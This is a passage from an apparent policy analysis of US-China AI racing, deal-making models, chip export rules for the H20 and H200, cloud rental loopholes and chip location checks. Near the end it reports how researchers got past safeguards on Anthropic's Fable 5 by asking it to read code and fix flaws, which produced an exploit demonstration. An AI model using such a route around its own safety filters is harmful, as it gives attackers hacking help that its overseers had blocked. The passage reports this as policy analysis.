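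If everyday advances are valuable enough to justify the research on their own, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. Preventing a race then requires a deal that both sides want. The laggard accepts only if it is far enough behind that its own chances are poor. The leader may offer to share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, unless accidents would do so much harm that the leader would share to stop even a distant laggard from experimenting.

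In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, a state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The winner gains 1 per round afterwards, and the loser loses 4. Both states accept the deal only if the leader is exactly two units ahead. If the lead is one unit, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would.

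When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in their model, no gap between the leader and the laggard allows an agreement. The laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader fears a race too little to keep sharing. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach.

These units do not correspond to months or chips, so Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail by seven months on average cannot show whether China is inside the range where a deal would work. But the model gives reason to doubt that a longer American lead always makes restraint easier to negotiate, since a leader that feels safe has less reason to offer anything.

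### Why payments can fail where shared knowledge works

A leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the laggard's threat to rejoin weakens. Eventually the leader can stop paying without starting a race.

Suppose the leader would stop paying once the gap reached ten units. At nine units, the laggard knows the payments are about to end, so it races while it still has some chance of winning. The leader expects this and stops paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two sides never make the deal. A single large payment up front also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

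Shared knowledge keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant, so the laggard could always go back to racing. This gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

For some parameter values in the model, payments persuade a rival not to race and sharing does not. Payments are most likely to fail when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries are slow, even the last stretch of payments lasts long enough to be worth waiting for.

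### When one side can cheat in secret

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this assumption in two versions of the model, each with one state unable to observe the other at all.

In the first version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's knowledge. It cannot profit openly from what it finds, and an accident would expose it. The laggard sometimes still gains by cheating, and a leader that expects cheating will not share. But if transformative AI is many rounds away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better by keeping its word.

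In the second version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. The deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has lost its lead has nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating. The deal still holds for some parameter values. Stafford and Trager did not test a version in which both sides lacked information at once, which may be closer to relations between Washington and Beijing.

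Better monitoring would still help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that can either race or keep to a safe pace. A safe pace can last under a wider range of conditions if outsiders learn of a company's hidden progress sooner, because rivals would then respond quickly to a breach by racing. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators, such as METR, in the companies as one way to detect such progress sooner. But racing is still possible however quickly it is detected, since a company that expects the others to race will race too.

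### Applying the result to chips and model access

Stafford and Trager did not model chips. They mention API access only in a footnote to their discussion of payments, as another way to compensate a laggard without sharing how the technology works. The rest of this argument is an inference from their model.

Model access resembles a payment if the supplier can cut it off and using it teaches little about building models. Suppose China stopped training frontier models in return for access to the best American ones. Its banks and factories would get useful tools, but its developers would lose practice with every generation of models they skipped. After a few years, Washington could cut off access without much fear that China would catch up. A Chinese government that foresaw this would have good reason to put the chance of losing access above one in six.

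The promise would be more credible if China could stay close to the frontier in some other way. It could keep its researchers and chips, and learn from open-weight models and published research. But a country that keeps everything it needs to race is harder to trust, so the United States would want more monitoring in return.

A rival that distils American models stays able to race, which gives the supplier more reason to keep its side of a bargain. Safeguards against distillation make model access safer to offer, but they also weaken that incentive, because they limit how much the rival can use access to build its own models. Distillation is still not desirable for the United States, because a developer that distils without promising anything in return gets help with racing.

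Renting chips to China would preserve its threat to race better than giving it access to models, because China would keep training models. But the deal would then have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Selling China the chips outright would preserve the threat best, but China could also use those chips to race, and would keep them if the deal collapsed.

A large American lead raises a similar problem. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an extremely dominant United States might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. But in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader often has the least reason to keep such a promise when its lead is very large. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits could end up worse off than before if the supplier withdrew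 them.

### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted IAEA safeguards.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed between themselves to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with the bomb and countries without it. In 1958, American intelligence had listed several of these countries as able to build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the final treaty commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials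 and information for peaceful uses.

Stafford and Trager think this history fits their result, because some countries were close enough to building a bomb that it was worth offering them a concession, and most were far enough away that they would accept one. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances probably explain part of that restraint, since many of these countries rely on a nuclear power for protection.

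Critics doubt that the treaty was really an exchange. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping countries that gave up weapons, and that it helped some countries that stayed outside the treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. Stafford and Trager also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian technology then persuaded some states to join, which is evidence for conditional access in particular.

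The NPT is a much better precedent for a bargain with India or the United Arab Emirates than for one with China. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty were third countries, while the two main rivals were both suppliers and kept their arsenals. The United States had earlier proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what stability would require.

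### Whether civilian help led to weapons

The exchange may have defeated its own purpose by bringing countries closer to a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even seemingly harmless civilian help, such as training scientists or supplying a reactor, made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's own assistance programme and found a similar link for aid on the fuel cycle, which covers producing and reprocessing reactor fuel.

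These findings match the last row of the table, where help makes trying more attractive by raising the chance of success. But countries that already want a bomb also have reason to ask for civilian help, which could explain some of the pattern. Fuhrmann also found that countries in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme. The treaty's conditions may have caused that, or countries with no interest in weapons may have been more willing to sign.

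Hymans (2011) took the opposite view, that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is the most detailed statistical reply, covering every country in every year from 1954 to 2000. Countries without a working power reactor started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.25 percent a year (about 14 programmes), and countries with one at 0.17 percent (about one programme).

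The result changes if reactors under construction also count, with rates of 0.51 percent with a reactor and 0.20 percent without, or about four and 11 programmes respectively. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, he found no clear difference. He acknowledges that having so few cases limits what the statistics can detect, so his result is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

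Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements and Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a reactor. Such a country may have gained knowledge, but it has no nuclear power supply for a foreign government to threaten.

Miller thinks reactors restrain governments in two ways. They attract inspectors and intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. They also make sanctions more painful, because most reactors need imported fuel. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. All but one of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to export only under safeguards.

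### How chips and models differ from reactors and fuel

Once delivered, a chip needs no further supplies from its maker, as if a reactor came with most of the fuel it would ever use. The threat of sanctions that Miller describes is therefore much weaker for chips than for reactors.

Access to an AI model is closer to reactor fuel, and a supplier can cut it off faster. But the cutoff would often do less harm, because a company that loses an American model can switch to a Chinese or open-weight one, whereas a country that loses reactor fuel is left with an idle power station that cost billions. That could change if whole industries came to depend on one model for work that the alternatives could not do.

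Nuclear inspectors can also check how enriched uranium is, since power reactors usually run on low-enriched uranium and a uranium bomb needs much higher enrichment. There is no such physical difference between a chip used to answer customers' questions and one used to train a frontier model. The number of chips and how they are connected give some indication of their use, but the same cluster can do either job.

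In Miller's account, the help that led governments to hold back was also of little direct use in competing with the supplier. Electricity from a reactor is worth about as much to a country whether or not its neighbour has a better reactor. But when a country uses AI to compete with others, an older model loses part of its value as soon as a competitor has a newer one. A rival that accepted second-best AI in return for restraint would be giving up a better version of what it received.

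## How China responded to partial access

Twice since 2025, the US government has lifted a ban on selling China a particular Nvidia chip in exchange for a share of the proceeds, first for the H20 and then for the much more powerful H200. It has never offered China chips in exchange for restraint, so these episodes are the nearest thing to a test of how China reacts to partial access. Both times, Chinese companies had been eager to buy from Nvidia, but the Chinese government held them back.

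### The H20

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began to require one. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended that month. In July the Trump administration said it would grant licences, and in August it settled on a price of 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

Chinese authorities discouraged use of the H20 after it returned to the market. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, roughly 1 percent of their level before the restriction.

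Nvidia blamed politics and growing competition in China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated aim of keeping China on American technology also gave Beijing an obvious reason to refuse. China lost fairly little by refusing the H20, because Huawei's 910C was already much faster at arithmetic. The H200 was harder to refuse, since Huawei had no chip to match it.

### What the January 2026 rule offered

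President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. On 13 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below both 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth (how fast a chip moves data in and out of memory). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. AMD's MI325X only just qualified, at about 20,900 TPP, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far over the limit.

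The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), lists the conditions. An exporter had to certify that the total TPP it sent to China and Macau was less than 50 percent of what it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and that the sales would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. The Chinese buyer needed procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter had to name remote users in China, Russia and several other countries.

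A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export, which also gave Washington a way to collect its share. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China had to pass through the United States, and on 14 January Trump put a 25 percent tariff on importing them, exempting chips for American data centres. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) suggests that this detour may have been a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The tariff covered only two of the chips that the rule allowed, the H200 and the MI325X, so Washington would earn nothing from the older H100, which it could also license for China.

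CNAS doubted that any exporter could truthfully make the promise about American supply. The H200 uses the same TSMC production process and packaging as the better Blackwell chips, and TSMC's chief executive had said that capacity for advanced chips was about three times short of demand. CNAS also thought the 50 percent cap was less firm than it looked, because the administration could change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time.

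### How much computing power the cap allowed

CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, about 85 percent of them to American customers. The allowance is half of the American total, or 850,000 chips. Including AMD's chips, calculated the same way, raises it to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had worldwide at the end of 2025. If the administration also licensed the H100 and the other chips below the limits, the total would reach 2.3 million.

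CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half the allowance. This figure is the average of two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, because Huawei was short of the fast memory they need. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of the stronger 910D. CNAS converted these forecasts to about 230,000 and 550,000 H200-equivalents, so the allowance was 1.6 to 3.9 times China's forecast production for the year.

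Chinese factories will produce more chips every year, while the allowance was close to a one-off. It depended on how many H200s Americans had bought in total, and American buyers had mostly moved on to Blackwell. If Chinese companies had used the whole allowance in 2026, they could have bought few more chips in 2027 unless Washington changed the terms. CNAS noted that the American lead would still widen if American computing power kept tripling every year and sales to China stayed fixed, but thought this would only reduce the harm from the sales.

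### What reached China

Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than the cap allowed. Press reports in late December 2025 put their 2026 orders at more than two million. But in January Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary". Beijing never published a ban. CNAS compares this approach with China's 2021 limits on fertiliser exports, which also worked through customs inspections and could be tightened or relaxed by officials.

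By February Beijing was reportedly approving some imports if the buyer also bought enough Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this as a "70:30" ratio, apparently 70 percent Chinese and 30 percent foreign. If Chinese factories produced as much computing power as CNAS expected, that ratio would let in about 167,000 H200s. In July the technology publication The Information reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

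Washington was much more generous. By May it had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). But in mid-July the head of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

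The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington allowed them, and by early November several large internet companies had received about that many. Even 10,000 chips are useful, since at peak 16-bit speed they would perform 10^26 operations in about 117 days. Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland, and allowed them to ship H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

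Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November. That would be more computing power than CNAS expected all of China's factories to produce in 2026. But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, says the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs about as much as an H100 did in 2025, roughly $31,000, those sales amount to about 77,000 chips. A stockpile of 600,000 would have cost more than $18 billion, and nearly all of it must have arrived after the July testimony. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted some sales as revenue, or other companies owned some of the chips. The sources may also have been wrong.

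Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. The lost business was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. Known deliveries to the mainland by December 2026 were therefore in the tens of thousands of chips, less than a tenth of the cap. An unknown number of others came through intermediaries.

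### Three hypotheses about Chinese self-sufficiency

American sales could affect China's effort to make its own chips in several ways. Each hypothesis below predicts different behaviour.

| Hypothesis | Chinese companies | Beijing | Computing power available to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reduce demand for Chinese chips | Buy from Nvidia instead of Huawei | Lets imports in and eases its own effort | Rises little, because imports replace Chinese chips |
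| Past denial has made self-sufficiency a fixed aim | Buy Chinese chips when told to | Keeps up its effort whatever Washington sells | Depends on how many imports Beijing allows |
| Sales add to China's effort | Buy from both | Uses imports to fill gaps and keeps up its effort | Rises by about as much as China imports |

Chinese companies behaved largely as the reduced-demand hypothesis predicts. Besides ordering H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules. At list price the cards would cost more than $35 billion, almost three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase shows that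 buyers still needed the H200, although *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argued that it had come too late because Chinese chips had already cornered the market.

These orders did not necessarily take any sales from Huawei, since it could not meet demand anyway. Beijing's import limits are better evidence that the orders might have done so later, because Beijing had little reason to keep H200s out for the sake of Chinese chipmakers unless it expected companies to prefer the H200. People who argue that sales create dependence may be right about Chinese companies, but they underestimate the Chinese government, which saw the same danger and stopped most of the sales.

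Beijing's conduct better fits the hypothesis of a fixed aim. The Institute for Security and Technology found in February 2026 that H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push to make its own AI chips. It expected the H200s to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, and thought Beijing might treat them as a stopgap until its own factories could make more chips. This judgement, based partly on working-group discussions, came only a month after the rule and before any large delivery, but nothing since then contradicts it. In November Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, although Chinese companies were short of computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke that month of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,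 Bessent says* (2026).

It is less clear that American denial created China's aim of building its own chip industry. H20 sales collapsed after Washington had blocked them and then allowed them again, which suggests that denial played a part. Yet China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and launched another in May 2024, while Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. Beijing would probably want a chip industry even if Washington had never restricted anything. Denial may have made the aim more urgent and Chinese companies easier to persuade.

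The conditions on a sale can have the same effect, because terms that make the sale safer for the United States can make the chip less attractive to China. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that stricter checks on customers raise a country's fears of espionage and give it another reason to rely on its own computing power. The Chinese regulator's complaint about tracking in the H20 is an example.

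There is also evidence that the few chips Beijing let in helped its effort. Officials reportedly said companies could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference. Under the 70:30 ratio, a company that wanted H200s also had to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, so an American sale could lead to an order for Huawei. This fits Wei Shaojun's remark that China imports chips to catch up.

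If 77,000 H200s went into use in 2026, they would add a modest amount to China's supply, about 20 percent of what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make. The full allowance would have more than tripled the supply, as opponents of the sales had feared, and Beijing was mainly responsible for preventing this. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies use abroad. An H200 that ByteDance keeps in a data centre outside the mainland does not appear in China's customs statistics but can still train ByteDance's models.

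The evidence suggests that the Chinese government will not give up its own chip industry and is using American chips to get through the shortage. As far as outsiders can see, sales at this level did not slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. The effect of unrestricted imports is unknown because Beijing did not allow them.

Beijing's caution also suggests that it is preparing for a long contest. A government that expected the race to be over in a year or two would presumably have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing instead accepted a shortage of computing power to protect an industry that Bessent thinks is many years behind. But its caution reduced China's access to computing power less than it seems, since Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

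### Why this is a weak test of graded access

China is only one case, and an unusual one, because it has a large chip industry to protect and a government that can tell private companies what to buy. The United Arab Emirates has no comparable industry, so it could react quite differently to the same offer.

The terms also kept changing. In 2025 Washington restricted the H20, made it legal again within about three months, and then added a charge. The House committee voted to put H200 sales under congressional review a week after the January rule took effect. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that in November the administration issued its restrictions on remote access on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* describes a cabinet divided over how to deal with the chips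 that had reached China.

In the invented example of a rival deciding whether to race, restraint stopped being the better choice once the chance of losing access passed one in six. A Chinese official looking at this record could easily put the chance higher. Beijing may therefore have rejected the chips because it considered the supplier unreliable, and might have accepted them on terms it expected to last. It may also have been bargaining. CNAS thought Beijing gained leverage by keeping its policy vague before a summit with Trump planned for April.

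Washington made both offers after years of denial, when Chinese companies had already started to adapt their software to Huawei's chips and Beijing had paid for new factories. Much of that money could not be recovered if Nvidia returned. The episodes therefore cannot show how China would have responded if Washington had offered stable, limited access in 2022 instead of a ban.

The most important limit of this evidence is that Washington asked for no restraint in return for the H200s, so China could accept every chip on offer and race as before. China's response helps show whether sales alone weaken its drive for self-sufficiency, which is only one part of racing, but it shows very little about whether China would trade restraint for access.

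Trump and Xi have discussed restraint in AI, but apparently separately from chips. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for the third time that year. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

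The meeting brought no breakthrough on chip controls. Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". Trump and Xi agreed on some general principles for AI three days after Washington had reduced China's access to chips, which suggests that the two countries can discuss safety without first reaching a deal on exports. But neither side gave up much by agreeing to the principles, since they do not limit the chips a country makes or the models it trains. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

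## Whether access can be limited, monitored and withdrawn

China had reason to doubt that American chips would keep coming, and the United States had reason to doubt that the chips would stay where they were sent. Graded access therefore works only if the supplier can enforce a country's limit and the country can rely on the access it is granted.

### How much gets past the limits

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips that smugglers bring into China. In the reports that AI Frontiers cites, estimates for 2024 range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

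Rented chips are easier to trace, because renting was mostly legal until November 2026 and some of the deals became public. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200s. At about 36,000 TPP each, those chips equal roughly 34,000 H100s, or two thirds of what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. At peak 16-bit speed they could perform 10^26 operations in 34 days. The deal is about 45 times the November 2026 rule's licensing threshold.

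A smaller deal drew more attention in Washington. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tom's Hardware puts the value at about $100 million and says the chips were allegedly bought for INF Tech after it signed up as a customer. Tan considers 2,300 chips enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Still, they have about as much computing power as 5,200 H100s, which at peak speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in nine days.

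The largest figure is for capacity that ByteDance had not yet used. CSIS expected it to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, which would power 350,000 to 480,000 H100s if all of it went to AI chips. That is more than most guesses at how many chips are smuggled in a year. Legal leasing may therefore have been as large a gap in the controls as smuggling.

### The argument over cloud controls

People who want to restrict rentals argue that it makes little sense to refuse a company a chip and then let it use the same chip over the internet. Tan adds that a Chinese company that can rent a Blackwell has less reason to accept conditions on buying an H200, so closing the rental market would increase the leverage gained from licensed sales.

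The main argument for waiting is that Washington can cut off access only once. While Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, the United States can threaten to cut them off if Chinese AI becomes more dangerous. Acting early gives up that threat and adds to Beijing's reasons to build its own chips. China can also retaliate. When Washington extended its export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing imposed broad limits on exports of rare earths, and the two sides then suspended both measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need.

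Rentals may also help American spies. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that trains its models on an American cloud may reveal how good those models are. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred data centres in third countries. The value of the intelligence is uncertain, and Chinese companies might not put their most sensitive work where Washington could see it.

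Any control would rely heavily on the cloud companies, because BIS already struggles to check what happens to physical chips. The companies would have to establish who their customers are and tell ordinary business computing from the training of a frontier model. Tan suggests concentrating on customers linked to companies already on American blacklists, with an audit once a customer rents more than a set amount of computing power. That would leave most customers alone, though it would catch large users more reliably than small ones.

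Congress has been trying to give BIS clearer authority over remote access since 2024, when a first version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let BIS require licences for remote use of controlled technology, as it does for exports, and punish violations. BIS would first have to find that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee (US Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The legislation was still in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*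 (2026).

A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

The November 2026 rule went ahead without either bill, but it covers only data centres abroad. Tan warned in May that such a restriction would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. If they do, the rule will have moved them to where the US government can monitor them most easily but has the least authority to license them.

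### What a location check can show

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 300 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A server in Bangkok would need a response within about five milliseconds to rule out China, because the border is only a little over 800 kilometres away. Signals in cables travel slower than light in empty space and rarely take the shortest path, so a chip is usually much closer than the calculated maximum.

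A slow response proves much less than a fast one, since a busy network can delay a signal even from the next building. A chip that does not respond may have left the country, or it may be broken or switched off, but inspectors can still use the missing response to decide where to look. Indonesian officials learned that chips were missing from the racks of Megaspeed's subsidiary only when they raided it, and routine checks might have alerted them earlier.

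A location check does not show who is using a chip. The chips INF Tech rented were in Indonesia, where their owner said they were, and would have passed every location check. A location check also does not show whether a chip is being used to train a model or to answer a bank's customers. Cloud companies have the technical means to find out how their chips are used, but they generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy.

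Such checks are therefore much better suited to limits on where chips go, such as a country cap, than to limits on who may use them or for what. They also create diplomatic problems. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips, and Beijing cited American calls for such tracking when it questioned the safety of the H20.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

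Anthropic found in June 2026 that it could cut off everybody's access to a model much more quickly than it could cut off only foreigners. Yet access to a model should be the easiest kind to control, because every request passes through the developer's servers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of partners for defending software. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about the workaround.

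At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence, effective immediately, before any foreign person could use two of its models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all users, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

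The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, gave the government's side in public, saying that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that this made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

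Anthropic replied that the method mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had found a few minor vulnerabilities, and in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable did not keep this ability from them, since a Chinese company already offered it. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response to it was "way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

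On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. That month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

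The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse quickly and set aside computing power for government tests. Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which is a much broader standard than stopping one method of evading a filter.

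### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement without public rulemaking. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This one applied to every foreigner. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls that breadth unprecedented.

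The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Given Mythos's capabilities, Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for concern about that risk, but no precedent for using this second power to restrict people of every nationality.

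Treating use of a model as an export was also new. The diffusion rule had left API access alone, BIS had long advised that remote use of software was not an export, and the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act because BIS seemed to lack this power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered two narrower theories. A control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might be needed to fix the problem. Dangerous answers could fit the legal definition of technology, which includes information needed to build or use controlled items. But a control on them would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

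One customer, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. The order's withdrawal left that question unresolved. In November BIS kept its older view that renting computing power is not an export, which is hard to reconcile with its June claim that using a model is one.

### Why a quick cutoff worries the customer

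In June the US government cut off access to the Fable and Mythos models worldwide within hours, which it could not have done with chips already sold. The ability to withdraw model access makes it safer to offer but also harder to rely on, and a rival that expects to lose access has little reason to hold back in return for it.

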